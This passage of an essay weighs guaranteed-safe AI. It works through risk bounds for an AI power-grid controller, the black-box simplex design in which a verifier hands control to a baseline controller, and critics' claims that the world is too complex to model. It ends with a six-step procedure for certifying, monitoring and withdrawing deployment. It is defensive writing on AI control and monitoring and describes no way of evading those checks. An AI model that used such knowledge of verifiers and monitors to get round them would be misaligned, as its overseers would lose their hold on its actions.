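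Stopping does not help if harm is already under way. In the earlier power grid example, at each step a normal grid has a 1% chance of becoming strained and a strained grid has a 10% chance of blacking out. Suppose the operator renews a one-step bound at every step and switches off the AI controller once the grid is strained. A normal grid cannot black out within one step, so she always renews the bound while the grid is normal. Over 100 steps, the grid has a 63% chance of becoming strained. If switching off the controller leaves the other probabilities unchanged, one in six of these episodes ends in a blackout. The total risk is therefore about 11%, even though every one-step bound was correct when she issued it.

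*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a design that addresses this problem, called the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system while a more conservative baseline controller stands by. The verifier checks whether two more steps with the advanced controller would take the system outside the region from which the baseline controller can bring it back to safety. If so, the baseline controller takes over at the next step. The verifier therefore only has to check about two steps ahead.

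The long-term safety of this design depends on the baseline controller. If the controller always returned a strained grid to normal, the risk in the example would be zero. If it succeeded 99% of the time, the risk over 100 steps would be about 0.6%. Someone would still have to establish that success rate from episodes of strain, which may be rare.

Some harms also appear long after the action that caused them. For example, an AI system might cancel maintenance on a transformer that fails a month later. A bound on failures within the next day would still hold on the day of the decision, and shutting the system down a week later would not prevent the failure unless someone also restored the maintenance. The specification should therefore count harm caused during the period, even if it appears afterwards. Certifying one day of operation can then require a month-long forecast.

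### The objection that the world is too complex to model

All of this assumes that someone can build a world model good enough to support a limit on risk. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this is unrealistic for the most serious AI threats, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and the physical world differs from any model of it. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations "over short periods of time".

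One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the computer's hardware would work or that the landing would succeed. An analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

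Living things are even harder to predict. Dickson argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need detailed data on the body's starting state, and a map of about one millionth of a human brain took scientists at Google 1.4 petabytes to store. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal amounts to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

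Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. This requires less information about the starting state, because the model only has to rule out dangerous values.

For the virus, Ammann suggests checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus enter. This involves modelling patches of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect a human. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, because it overstates the risk. The bound would cover only the harm in its specification, so it wouldn't rule out a virus that destroyed crops.

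Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers behind the guaranteed-safe framework, gives a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He proposed letting DNA synthesis machines make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The proof then has to show only that the machine obeys the list. This makes the modelling problem much smaller, but the board still has to judge the biological risk of each sequence.

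Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, they say, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers another kind of guarantee, but an accurate enough model may not exist, and not deploying the system remains an option.

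Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework, doubts in another comment on Ammann's post that anyone can build models that are both sound and informative. A model that allows for every possibility is sound, but it may never permit the system to act. The Gaussian example shows how quickly allowing for unknowns can make a bound less useful. At 3.5 days ahead, the share of certified days falls from 37% to 9% if the operator must allow for an increase of up to half a standard deviation, and to 1% for an increase of up to a full one.

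In one of Ammann's own examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified bound on its error. Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when real data depart from the approximation and switch to a backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but sees no point in it for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee. A guarantee and a monitor can be compatible if the guarantee explicitly depends on the model being right, because the monitor then checks that condition. However, a monitor that collects data mostly in ordinary conditions would still provide little evidence about rare ones.

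The two sides disagree less about where to begin. Ammann thinks the framework is best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and is unsuitable for making chatbots safe. Dickson expects formal verification to remain valuable for finding faults in software, including software that runs infrastructure. In the 2026 plan for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann writes that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers has become less likely.

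Dickson's objection is strongest for open-ended harms over long periods, where nobody can list everything that might matter. The reply is convincing for narrower systems with a known safe state, because cautious limits can replace exact predictions there. But evidence about rare conditions is still needed to show that the limits are high enough in the states that lead to harm.

### A decision procedure

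1. Specify the harm, the limit ε and the period T. Include harm that actions during the period cause later. Make T long enough to cover a safe shutdown or a handover to a backup.
2. Decide whether the AI system can change the risk. If it can, use a model that predicts the effects of its actions, or assume the worst effect that the evidence allows.
3. If it can't, and conditions are stable, compare ε with an upper confidence limit on the probability of harm over the whole period. If that upper limit is below ε, use the base-rate bound, but refuse any period that available information shows to be more dangerous.
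4. Otherwise, certify only periods for which a cautious upper limit on the model's risk is at most ε. At each lead time, record the share of periods certified and how often harm followed, with an upper confidence limit on that frequency.
5. Take as the horizon the longest lead time up to which every one of those upper confidence limits is at most ε. If the horizon is shorter than T, or too few periods qualify for the system to be useful, redesign the system or don't deploy it.
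6. Renew the bound only while a safe way to stop remains available, and count every renewal towards the total limit. Withdraw it if monitoring shows that the conditions or the model's errors have changed.
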